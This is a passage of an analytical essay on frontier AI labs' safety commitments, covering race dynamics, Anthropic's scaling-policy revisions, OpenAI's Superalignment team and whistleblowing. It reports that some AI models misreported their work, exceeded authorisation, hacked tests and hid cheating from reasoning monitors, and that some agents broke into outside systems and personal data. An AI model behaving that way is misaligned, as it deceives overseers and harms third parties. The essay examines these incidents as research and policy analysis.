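Version 3.0 replaces the general commitment with promises that depend on what competitors do. The promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams.

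| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All close competitors have strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

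None of these promises covers a close race with a careless rival, which is the case the must-lead argument is about. In such a race, Anthropic would keep its existing protections and publish its risk assessment, but it has not promised to wait.

Zarkesh is right that Anthropic withdrew the pause commitment, but the commitment was never as firm as many people thought. The first version included an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception in version 2.0, which said it might lower its safeguards if any rival was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic's safeguards therefore already depended on its rivals' conduct sixteen months before it withdrew the commitment.

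A less noticed revision supports Zarkesh better. The old policy required Anthropic to make a written case for safety once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Version 3.0 removes that checkpoint on the way to recursive self-improvement and keeps a much higher threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

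Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favorably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred that a company admit what it won't do rather than leave in place a promise it would break. But they feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. They also pointed out that if no company can risk being careful alone, Anthropic should be pressing much harder for regulation. Amodei's November proposals for legislation partly address that criticism.

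### A race between two companies that both want safety

Two companies can end up racing even if both care only about avoiding a disaster. Suppose each puts the risk of disaster at 10% if it finishes first and 20% if its rival does. If both go at the same speed, they are equally likely to win. If only one slows down, the other wins. If both slow down, they have time for safety work that halves the risk.

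The table shows one company's estimate of the risk. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for a company that trusts its rival much less and puts the risk from a rival's victory at 40%.

| What the companies do | Rival's risk is 20% | Rival's risk is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 15% | 25% |
| Both slow down | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| This company races, rival slows | 10% | 10% |
| This company slows, rival races | 20% | 40% |

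With the rival at 20%, each company prefers to slow down if the other does (7.5% against 10%) and to race if the other races (15% against 20%). Game theorists call this an assurance problem. Both companies want the same result, and each only needs enough confidence that the other will slow down. Here, a company should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

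If each company puts the risk from its rival at 40%, racing is the better choice whatever the other does. It lowers the risk from 12.5% to 10% if the other company slows down, and from 40% to 25% if the other races. Both therefore race and face a 25% risk, although both would have preferred to slow down together and face 12.5%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and distrust alone has produced it. An agreement would now need some way to punish or prevent cheating, because each company would want to cheat even if it was certain that the other would comply.

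The point at which this happens depends on how much good the extra time would do. Let $p$ be the risk if a company wins, $q$ the risk if its rival wins, and $h$ the fraction of the risk that remains when both slow down. A company will want to match a rival that slows down as long as

$$\frac{h(p+q)}{2} < p, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad q < p\left(\frac{2}{h} - 1\right)$$

If slowing halves the risk, cooperation can last until a company thinks its rival is three times as dangerous as itself. If slowing cuts the risk to a quarter, the limit rises to seven times. A company can therefore cooperate with a less trustworthy rival if researchers can use the extra time to make AI safer. This is one reason Amodei's change of mind between 2023 and 2026 matters.

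The two companies in the 40% case can't both be right, since each believes the other is four times as dangerous. If they were equally careful and knew it, neither could lower the risk by racing to win. But one of them may be more careful. A company that is right to believe this about itself would make the same argument as one that is merely conceited.

This model leaves out money, which gives companies a reason to race whatever they believe about safety. It also leaves out everyone except the two developers. If a third developer is close behind and won't slow down, the other two gain less from slowing down.

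Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a more general race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team in their model has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety, $s$, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will be safe. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety finishes first. The teams also feel a degree of enmity toward each other, $e$. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

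Suppose there are two teams that know each other's ability, and one is ahead by $\Delta$. A safe win is worth 1 to a team, a rival's safe win is worth $1 - e$, and a disaster is worth nothing. The team behind expects $(1 - e)s$ if it lets the leader win, so it will cut its own safety level as far as that in order to overtake. To stay in front, the leader can afford a safety level of only

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

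up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the leader picks a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50%, and at 0.2 or below the leader can afford to be completely safe.

Both sides of the dispute can cite this result. A larger lead lets the leader take more precautions, which is a reason to want a careful company well ahead. But less enmity between teams also allows more precautions, without anyone having to pull ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can increase the danger, which counts against founding another company to make the race safer.

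Enmity in their model differs from distrust in the simpler game. A company might not want a rival to win because it expects an accident, or because it fears what the rival would do with a system that worked perfectly, as OpenAI's founders feared about DeepMind. Better safety practices could ease only the fear of an accident.

### Whether Anthropic is right to distrust its rivals

If distrust can cause a race, it matters whether the distrust is accurate. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's distrust is exaggerated, and that its "dogmatic and hawkish" views of China and its competitors have hampered cooperation. He formed this opinion after hundreds of conversations outside the company, including with employees of other developers. As he saw competitors coming to share Anthropic's worries, he found it harder to dismiss the thought that his own work had done harm.

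He had once been frightened of OpenAI himself, because it seemed careless and too relaxed about some of the risks, according to ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site relaying a Business Insider report. He now thinks he was also too prejudiced against Sam Altman. While still at Anthropic, he had described its culture as a "hive mind", but hadn't realised that the company's distrust might be turning potential partners into enemies. He argues that a company can't lead by example once it has alienated the people it hopes to influence, and he wants Altman and Amodei to talk to each other more.

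Some of OpenAI's recent behaviour fits his more generous view. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, has called the race towards recursive self-improvement risky, and Fortune (2026) reports that he favours both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. In November OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text, which developers normally guard closely. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch", though he notes that OpenAI may also expect to benefit from a pacing rule based on those figures.

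Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give a reason for caution about disclosure. In their model, the danger rises when teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities, because a team that knows how close its rival is knows how much safety it must give up to win. But the teams in the model can't make agreements. Zarkesh values disclosure as a step towards an agreement, which is unlikely to last if nobody can check that it is being kept.

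Anthropic has reasons for its distrust too. OpenAI made departing staff sign away their right to criticise it, and its agents broke into Hugging Face. Isolation isn't always a sign of prejudice, either. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to refuse to sign a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its rivals may have resented that, but a careful company might well refuse, because a developer can't recall such a model if it turns out to be dangerous.

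Anthropic declined to comment on Zarkesh's letter, according to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026). The closest thing to a reply is Amodei's general defence of the company's strategy.

### The race to the top

To keep the race to the top going, Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few candidates do this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He thinks people underestimate all this because it happens quietly and in many places at once.

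His best example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic, and some companies copied the filters it had built to block help with biological weapons. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such frameworks and note that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on them. Critics of Anthropic would have trouble naming an outside campaign that changed as many companies' written rules so quickly.

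Anthropic says the need to comply with the policy also pushed it to develop better filters, which it put into use in May 2025. Doing so at a reasonable cost made it harder for other companies to claim that such protections were impractical.

By its own account, Anthropic has also sometimes put caution ahead of keeping its lead. It held back the first Claude and recently delayed its next frontier pretraining run. Amodei says it has also given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead at many other points.

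Anthropic's contribution to the progress elsewhere is harder to judge. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea of a scaling policy. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to produce safety frameworks. Anthropic's example probably made it easier for companies to agree, but many might have written something similar without it.

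Companies can copy each other's exceptions as easily as their safeguards. In April 2025, six months after Anthropic allowed itself to lower its protections if rivals lacked them, OpenAI announced that it might do the same. Nobody has shown that OpenAI got the idea from Anthropic. But if Anthropic deserves credit when others imitate its rules, it also bears some responsibility when it weakens them. Williams and Freund had this concern about version 3.0.

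Defenders of the strategy sometimes claim that a company can't do much for safety from second place. It may have less money for research, no access to the most advanced models and less influence over governments. Anthropic's reasoning in version 3.0 relies on this kind of claim. Amodei makes a weaker one in a footnote, conceding that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. If he is right, Anthropic would lose only some of its influence by falling to second place.

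The two-company game suggests a better defence. When a rival adopts Anthropic's safety methods, the risk from that rival winning falls, perhaps from 40% to 20%. The two companies can then slow down together, because neither gains by cheating. Publishing a safety method could therefore both make the rival's AI safer and weaken the reason to race.

### Running two races at once

In his reply to Amodei's November essay, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which encourages its rivals to do both. This might be a good trade if the industry's best practices were good enough, but he thinks Anthropic's are "still woefully inadequate". Since Amodei admits that a race to the top works from second place, Mowshowitz sees little reason for Anthropic to push the frontier.

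He likes the idea of having recruits explain their choice to the companies they rejected, but suspects the explanations may mislead. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may mention whatever practice Anthropic is proud of, and a rival will then overestimate how much recruits care about it.

Mowshowitz also thinks the strategy assumes that competent engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small, and that Amodei doesn't defend this assumption. He doesn't see why Amodei is confident that Anthropic would realise in time if it needed to stop. A promise to stop if one loses confidence isn't worth much without some idea of what evidence would cause that loss, especially from people whose colleagues and wealth give them reasons to stay confident.

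The harm from the capabilities race is also uncertain. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has accelerated AI significantly by advancing the frontier itself, by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, and by helping Chinese developers, who have learned from its models through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). He does not estimate the size of any of these effects, and doing so would be difficult without knowing what OpenAI and Google would have done if Anthropic had never existed.

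In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning it and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that kept every company in its present position would serve Anthropic's interests very well. This doesn't show that Amodei's proposal is wrong, since a company may profit from a good rule. But if Anthropic backed a rule that would probably make it lose the lead, that would be much better evidence of his priorities. Zarkesh doubts that Anthropic would find this easy, because every possible rule has flaws and even its own people may struggle to tell whether they object to the flaws or to losing the lead.

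### What safety staff add to the argument

The claim that one company is more careful than another needs evidence. Outsiders can't see most of what happens inside a frontier developer, but they can see that it employs well-known safety researchers, publishes their papers and has a long policy on catastrophic risk. A safety team is therefore part of the case for letting its company lead, whatever its members think about racing, and a developer without one could hardly make that case.

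Critics call this safety-washing, which means using safety work or safety staff to make a company look more careful than its conduct warrants. Some critics use the term for deliberate deception, but safety-washing can happen without any. Even if the researchers are sincere and their work is excellent, the company may get more trust than it has earned.

The old pause commitment is probably the best-documented example at Anthropic. Most readers seem to have thought it binding. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it, though a footnote stated the exception. For more than two years, then, Anthropic was known for a stricter promise than it had made. But a company interested only in appearances would be unlikely to publish the risk reports that Anthropic now does. Mowshowitz finds that such reports, from Anthropic and its rivals, often contain material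 that is very alarming or embarrassing to the companies.

Safety staff can also encourage a race by doing their jobs well. Suppose that each of the two companies puts its own risk at 20% and its rival's at 40%. Slowing down together would bring the risk to 15%, and neither would gain by cheating, because racing alone would give 20%. Then each company's safety team halves its own system's risk to 10% but keeps its methods secret, so each company still puts its rival's risk at 40%. Racing alone would now give 10%, which is lower than the 15% from slowing down together, so the companies are back in the prisoner's dilemma. If they had been slowing down together and now race, the risk by each company's estimate rises from 15% to 25%. If they had been racing all along, the teams' work lowers it from 30% to 25%.

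Sharing the methods changes the result if it also halves each company's estimate of the risk from its rival, to 20%. The companies are then back in the assurance problem and can lower the risk to 7.5% by slowing down together. Whether a safety team makes a race better or worse may therefore depend on whether its company publishes the team's discoveries and believes that its rivals are using them.

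Safety staff are also less able than they may seem to judge whether their company is more careful than its rivals. They know a great deal about their own company's precautions but much less about anyone else's, and what they hear about rivals comes largely from colleagues who left those rivals in disapproval. Their presence is reasonable evidence that a company takes some care, but weak evidence that it takes more care than its competitors, which the must-lead argument requires.

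## What safety staff can change from inside a company

Safety staff can improve a company's reputation without changing anything it does. Most people who take these jobs hope to do more, whether by doing research on models that outsiders can't use, building safeguards into products, advising on releases, writing safety policy, or winning over their colleagues and leaders.

### What each kind of influence needs

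Researchers studying unreleased models need access, computing power and permission to publish. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reports that in 2023 Evan Hubinger and his colleagues at Anthropic were trying to train a version of Claude to deceive its users. The model's stated goal was to be helpful, but it also had a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team wanted to know whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would remove the deception. Someone who can only send questions to a finished model can't run this experiment. But the findings make the next model safer only if the people who train it use them.

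Safety staff can add a safeguard to a product only if the people who build and sell it cooperate, and those people will resist anything that makes the product slow, expensive or annoying. A team can get a safeguard adopted more easily if customers also like the result, so the commercial value that critics object to in safety methods such as RLHF is an advantage here. Few customers would pay extra for a filter against biological weapons, so the team building one has to keep it cheap.

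Staff who advise against a release need a test that finds the fault in time and a manager who will accept a delay. A written policy can help, because staff can appeal to a rule the company adopted before it had a finished product to sell. In May 2025 evaluators found that Claude Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons. The model became the first to get the stronger protections that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls AI Safety Level 3.

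Safety staff who write a rule also need enough influence to defend it later, because the company can weaken it. In the 2023 version of the same policy, Anthropic promised to define the fourth safety level, including the warning signs to test for, before it reached the third. It dropped that promise in an October 2024 revision, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that it still set thresholds for the fourth level, but Obsolete found that the detailed warning signs were missing.

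Safety staff don't need chips or formal authority to persuade decision-makers, but they do need their trust. At Anthropic the decision-makers are the founders, who Mowshowitz notes jointly control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. A researcher can change a great deal by convincing them, but has few other people to appeal to if that fails.

### Ten people in a careless company

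Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, argued in *Ten people on the inside* (2025) that a few safety staff could do a lot of good even in a careless company. He imagines a company whose leaders talk about AI risk in general but don't take seriously the possibility that their own systems will turn against them. About ten employees do. They have little political capital, so they have to be easier for the company to tolerate than to fire.

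This limits them to measures that use few resources and don't make anyone else's job harder, since colleagues will undo anything else. But fast-growing companies often let staff start projects without much permission, and Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could use that freedom to reduce the risk substantially. Many more worried people work outside such a company than inside it, and they could help by doing research that the ten can use.

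The argument applies only to the first few safety staff at a company. Shlegeris says it doesn't apply to Anthropic, where many people would already try to put sensible precautions in place and one more would add much less. On this view, safety researchers who implement precautions do the most good at the companies they would least like to join.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, raised a practical objection in the comments. He thinks almost anything useful disturbs other people's work, since even asking another team for information takes up its time. Shlegeris had imagined the ten people getting 3% of the company's computing power. Their share by headcount would be 1% in a company with 1,000 researchers, but Shah guessed they would get about 0.3%, because managers would see their work as less useful than other projects. He still thought that would be enough to do useful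 research.

Other readers doubted that ten typical safety researchers would have the political skill for the job, and one of the plan's defenders agreed that at least some would need unusually much. The company might also decide that worried people cause trouble and stop hiring them, or move its most sensitive work to a small group and hide it from them.

Nobody has tested Shlegeris's idea directly, but OpenAI once had a safety team in a much stronger position than the ten people he describes. The team had about 25 members and a co-founder in charge, and OpenAI had publicly promised it computing power.

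### The promise to the Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023).

OpenAI's Superalignment team never received anything close to the 20% of computing power it was promised, according to about half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. The team got a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budgets, and when it asked for more chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and the sources said Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those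 involved in the decisions. The team did publish a study in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said a shortage of chips blocked its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned, and folded its work into broader research, as Goldman (2024) reported.

The sources were anonymous and said they feared losing their jobs or shares. Leike gave much the same account under his own name, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share of compute at only 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

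The wording of the promise left managers much discretion. One source said that nobody told the team whether 20% meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it at the end. The team lasted a little over ten months, so on an even schedule it should have received only about 4% by then. OpenAI had also promised the computing power for the whole problem of controlling superintelligence, and it expected other teams to contribute to that work.

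The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units, of which OpenAI promised 20. If OpenAI used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, it would use 1,500 over the four years, and the 20 units would be 1.3% of the total. A company could keep such a promise in full while devoting a small and shrinking share of its computing power to the problem.

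A more generous explanation for the refusals may be that Altman and Greg Brockman believed the chips would do more for safety elsewhere. When Leike left, they said OpenAI would put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing and less on theoretical methods for future ones. But if the company had changed its mind, it could have said so publicly and revised its promise instead of turning down one request after another.

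### The board's attempt to remove Altman

The board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had formal power that safety staff lack, and in November 2023 it dismissed Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. The board said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with it but did not accuse him of any particular safety failure, so the dispute was at most partly about safety.

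After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, the staff rebelled, and Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned, while Sutskever and others who had been involved left the board. The staff had shown that they could defeat the board, even though it legally controlled the company, but they used that power to bring Altman back.

The attempt probably made things harder for the Superalignment team. Sutskever never came back to work, and Kahn's sources said he was the only person on the team with enough standing to argue successfully for its share of chips. Five sources said the chip shortage got worse after the dispute, though another said the team had faced it from the start.

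Anthropic's structure might not prevent a similar outcome. An outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, but according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule it. They could win by voting, whereas OpenAI's chief executive and staff won by threatening to break up the company.

### Research that reached the training process

Company teams have had clearer success with research. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that sometimes cheated on coding tasks, such as by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A weaker model could often catch the cheating by reading the first model's written reasoning. But when the researchers penalised the first model for writing that it intended to cheat, it learned to hide this and kept cheating. They advised developers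 not to put strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning. Outsiders would have struggled to do this study because it required control over the training and access to reasoning that OpenAI mostly hides from users.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on some of the company's real training tasks and found that it also became more likely to sabotage safety research and fake good behaviour. One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks. It still cheated, but the bad behaviour largely stopped spreading to other situations. Anthropic says it uses this method in training Claude.

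Here staff found a problem, proposed a fix and saw their employer adopt it. Anthropic is the only source for the adoption, though. The method also hasn't solved the wider problem, since models from both companies broke into outsiders' computers during tests in 2026.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. In internal tests, the model was less likely than its predecessor to give up before finishing a task, but more likely to misreport what it had done and to go beyond what the user had authorised. It sometimes used outside tools or services without asking, even when that could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

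On 28 September OpenAI said that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal in an interview that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain said that safety involves a trade-off and that OpenAI keeps a particularly high bar for models it releases to users.

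This is the best documented recent case of safety testing stopping a release at a frontier developer. On the day Anthropic released a new model, the company named the faults and gave up a launch planned for the following month. But Jain was speaking for OpenAI, so the interview doesn't show whether the safety staff had to fight for the decision or everyone quickly agreed. Even a company with no interest in catastrophic risk might have held Astra back, because its faults would also have annoyed customers, who can't leave an agent to work alone if it may misreport what it did.

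OpenAI didn't abandon the underlying model either. It planned to train the model further with reinforcement learning for future versions of GPT-6, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI delayed a product but didn't decide to stop developing more capable systems.

### Anthropic's delay and its staff transfers

On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". He said the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run the model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in full. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more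 than a few months apart.

He also said that no security incident, or credible fear of one, had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI, which had delayed training in September after one of its models got around its restrictions and reached the internet.

Anthropic was also reassigning more than 100 additional technical employees to safety-related projects, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, and had postponed some releases because its safeguards against misuse weren't strong enough. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported that about 150 product engineers had moved to security work since April. If the two groups don't overlap, they total about 250 people, a little under 5% of the company's September workforce. These transfers may matter more than the delay, because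 the work can continue after training starts.

Safety work took only about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July, according to Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*. In its draft prospectus, the company told investors that it had to divide limited funds between computing power, staff and safety, and that the returns on its safety investments were uncertain. It held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the time, but had committed to spending several times that on computing.

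### Whether outsiders can check the delay

The technology newsletter Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see when it begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough. Meanwhile, it released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares started trading. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a model and would now spend the time on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. If so, the delay would not reduce how much Anthropic uses its chips.

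The best evidence that the delay is real comes from Anthropic's share prospectus, filed publicly on 26 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company told investors it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month, and warned that such pauses could postpone revenue and put it behind its competitors. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, which is why even Tech Trenches believes Anthropic changed something. Regulators can also ask a company to substantiate its claims while they review a filing, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains.

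But the disclosure is limited evidence. It appeared among the risk factors, where companies list anything that might hurt shareholders, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. A regulator's request for more information is also very different from an inspection of a training schedule. The prospectus gave protection against theft as the reason for the delay, while Amodei also mentioned alignment five weeks later. Better security reduces the danger to the public, since a thief could strip out a model's safeguards, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so the company had a good commercial reason to wait.

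It is also hard to judge how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, which suggests investors weren't worried about lost time. But Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic had little reason to invent a delay for that document.

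A reader who defended Anthropic argued that someone inside would probably expose the company if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. This is reasonable, since many employees would have to know the truth, but it depends on their being willing and able to speak out.

Amodei also announced an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security research are exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay doesn't name anyone to check that the company follows the rule. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made the same complaint about Anthropic's earlier pauses, telling Fortune that companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Embedded evaluators could make the pacing somewhat more predictable and verifiable if the company gave them its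 training schedule in advance and let them report any changes.

### What caused the decisions of 2026

Even if a delay is real, safety staff may not have caused it. OpenAI was already in trouble when it shelved Astra. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and training of its most advanced models was still on hold. Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June and was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Asianet Newsable reported that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. If OpenAI had released a model that it knew would exceed its authority and misreport its actions, it would have given its opponents strong evidence against it.

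Anthropic's prospectus describes incidents of its own, in which four models accessed real computer systems during tests because an error had left the test environment connected to the internet. The sessions lasted from 10 to 34 hours. One model found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system and reached an individual's personal data. Anthropic then suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning, according to NDTV. Those pauses were clearly a response to the incidents. Amodei says the pretraining delay was not, but he had written in September that the attack on Hugging Face was one of his reasons for wanting slower progress.

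Anthropic also had business reasons for caution. It warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier company could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Amodei's first essay on pacing appeared after Coxon's resignation and the summer's hacks, but before the share sale. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers therefore took it for marketing, while others thought it didn't go nearly far enough.

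These pressures don't rule out a contribution from staff, because an incident and a safety team can strengthen each other's effect. Suppose a company holds back a flawed model only if somebody finds the flaw and the leaders then act on it. A safety team raises the chance of finding the flaw from 20% to 80%. A recent scandal raises the chance that leaders act on it from 20% to 70%. Multiplying the two chances gives the probability that the company holds the model back:

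| | No recent scandal | After a scandal |
|---|---|---|
| Without a safety team | 4% | 14% |
| With a safety team | 16% | 56% |

In this invented example, the safety team raises the probability by 12 percentage points in quiet times and by 42 after a scandal. The scandal adds 10 points at a company without a safety team and 40 at a company with one. Together they add 52 points, much more than the 22-point sum of their separate effects, so there is no single right way to divide the credit. A lawsuit or a protest campaign could take the place of the scandal, and then campaigners who think they forced a decision and staff who think they made it possible could both be right.

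In the Astra case, OpenAI's testers deserve credit for finding the faults and describing them precisely enough for the company to act, but it is much less clear that they made its leaders willing to do so.

The evidence that staff influenced Anthropic's delay is weaker still. Amodei wrote that "we recently decided" to require a higher standard, which could mean that the security team had been asking for months or that the founders proposed it themselves. The founders were worried about AI before they hired any of these people. Cautious leaders tend to hire large safety teams and also to make cautious decisions, so the two can occur together even if the team changes nothing.

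The public record is also skewed toward safety recommendations that companies accepted. Companies are likely to announce these, while outsiders usually hear about rejected ones only through leaks or resignations. Nobody outside knows how many times staff at either company asked for a delay in 2026 and didn't get it. A list of recommendations, with the date of each and the company's response, would reveal far more about the staff's influence than another successful example, and an evaluator could publish the totals without revealing trade secrets.

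A rough comparison of the two episodes at OpenAI suggests that staff have the most influence when agreeing requires little of the company or when outside pressure makes refusal difficult. In 2023 and 2024 the Superalignment team wanted a large amount of computing power for a problem that seemed years away. OpenAI refused, and few outsiders would have noticed. In September 2026 OpenAI acted on the testers' findings, at a time when customers would soon have discovered the faults for themselves and a court and a Senate subcommittee were paying attention.

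## What happens when safety staff speak out, organise or resign

Staff who can't persuade their company in a meeting can try to make it harder for the company to refuse. They may argue with managers, sign a joint letter, take information to a regulator or journalist, or resign and say why.

Internal dissent works only if managers need the goodwill of people who are hard to replace. A joint letter shows managers and other employees how many people share a worry, and gives each signer some safety in numbers. Whistleblowers give outsiders facts that the company has withheld, so that a court or government can act on them. A public resignation may reveal no new facts, and works mainly as evidence of sincerity, because people tend to believe someone who has just given up a large salary.

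### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called "exit", or complain, which he called "voice". Managers pay more attention to a complaint from someone whose threat to leave is credible. But once the critic has left, they can no longer use that threat, and nobody raises the complaint in meetings.

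In November 2023, OpenAI's staff forced the board to take Sam Altman back by threatening to resign. The threat was credible because so many of them made it at once and Microsoft had offered them jobs. A single safety researcher has much less leverage, and a manager who finds that researcher tiresome may be glad to accept the resignation.

Hirschman also saw that people can't fully leave some organisations, because they go on living with the results. An AI researcher who resigns still lives in a world with the company's models, so the real choice is whether to criticise the company from inside or from outside.

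Critics who stay can lose their influence without noticing. Hirschman cited James Thomson, a former American official who had watched colleagues in the Johnson administration argue against the Vietnam War. Their superiors treated them as the official dissenters, listened politely and discounted their now predictable objections. A safety team could easily end up in the same position.

### The departures and letter of 2024

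In spring 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike all left OpenAI. The company soon announced that it had formed a Safety and Security Committee, which included many of its existing directors, and that it had begun training its next frontier model. VentureBeat described the committee as an attempt to address safety concerns on the company's own terms.

About a week later, on 4 June, thirteen current and former employees published an open letter. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues argued that staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, because governments didn't yet oversee them effectively. They asked the companies to make four commitments:

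1. To stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and never to punish critics through their vested equity.
2. To set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. To let staff raise such concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

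The fourth was the most demanding because companies treat almost everything as confidential. William Saunders, one of the signatories, explains in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that "confidential" covers trade secrets but also internal discussions and safety systems of no use to a competitor. An employee could therefore break a contract by describing a danger, even if the disclosure didn't help a rival. Saunders wanted a process that didn't rely on trusting the company to deal with the problem itself.

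The letter's direct results are hard to identify. OpenAI had already released most former staff from their promises not to criticise it in May, after press reports about its exit agreements, so the letter did not cause that change. The signatories' legal argument has remained relevant. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower rules protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared involved nothing illegal. The main whistleblower bill now before the US Congress is meant to close that gap.

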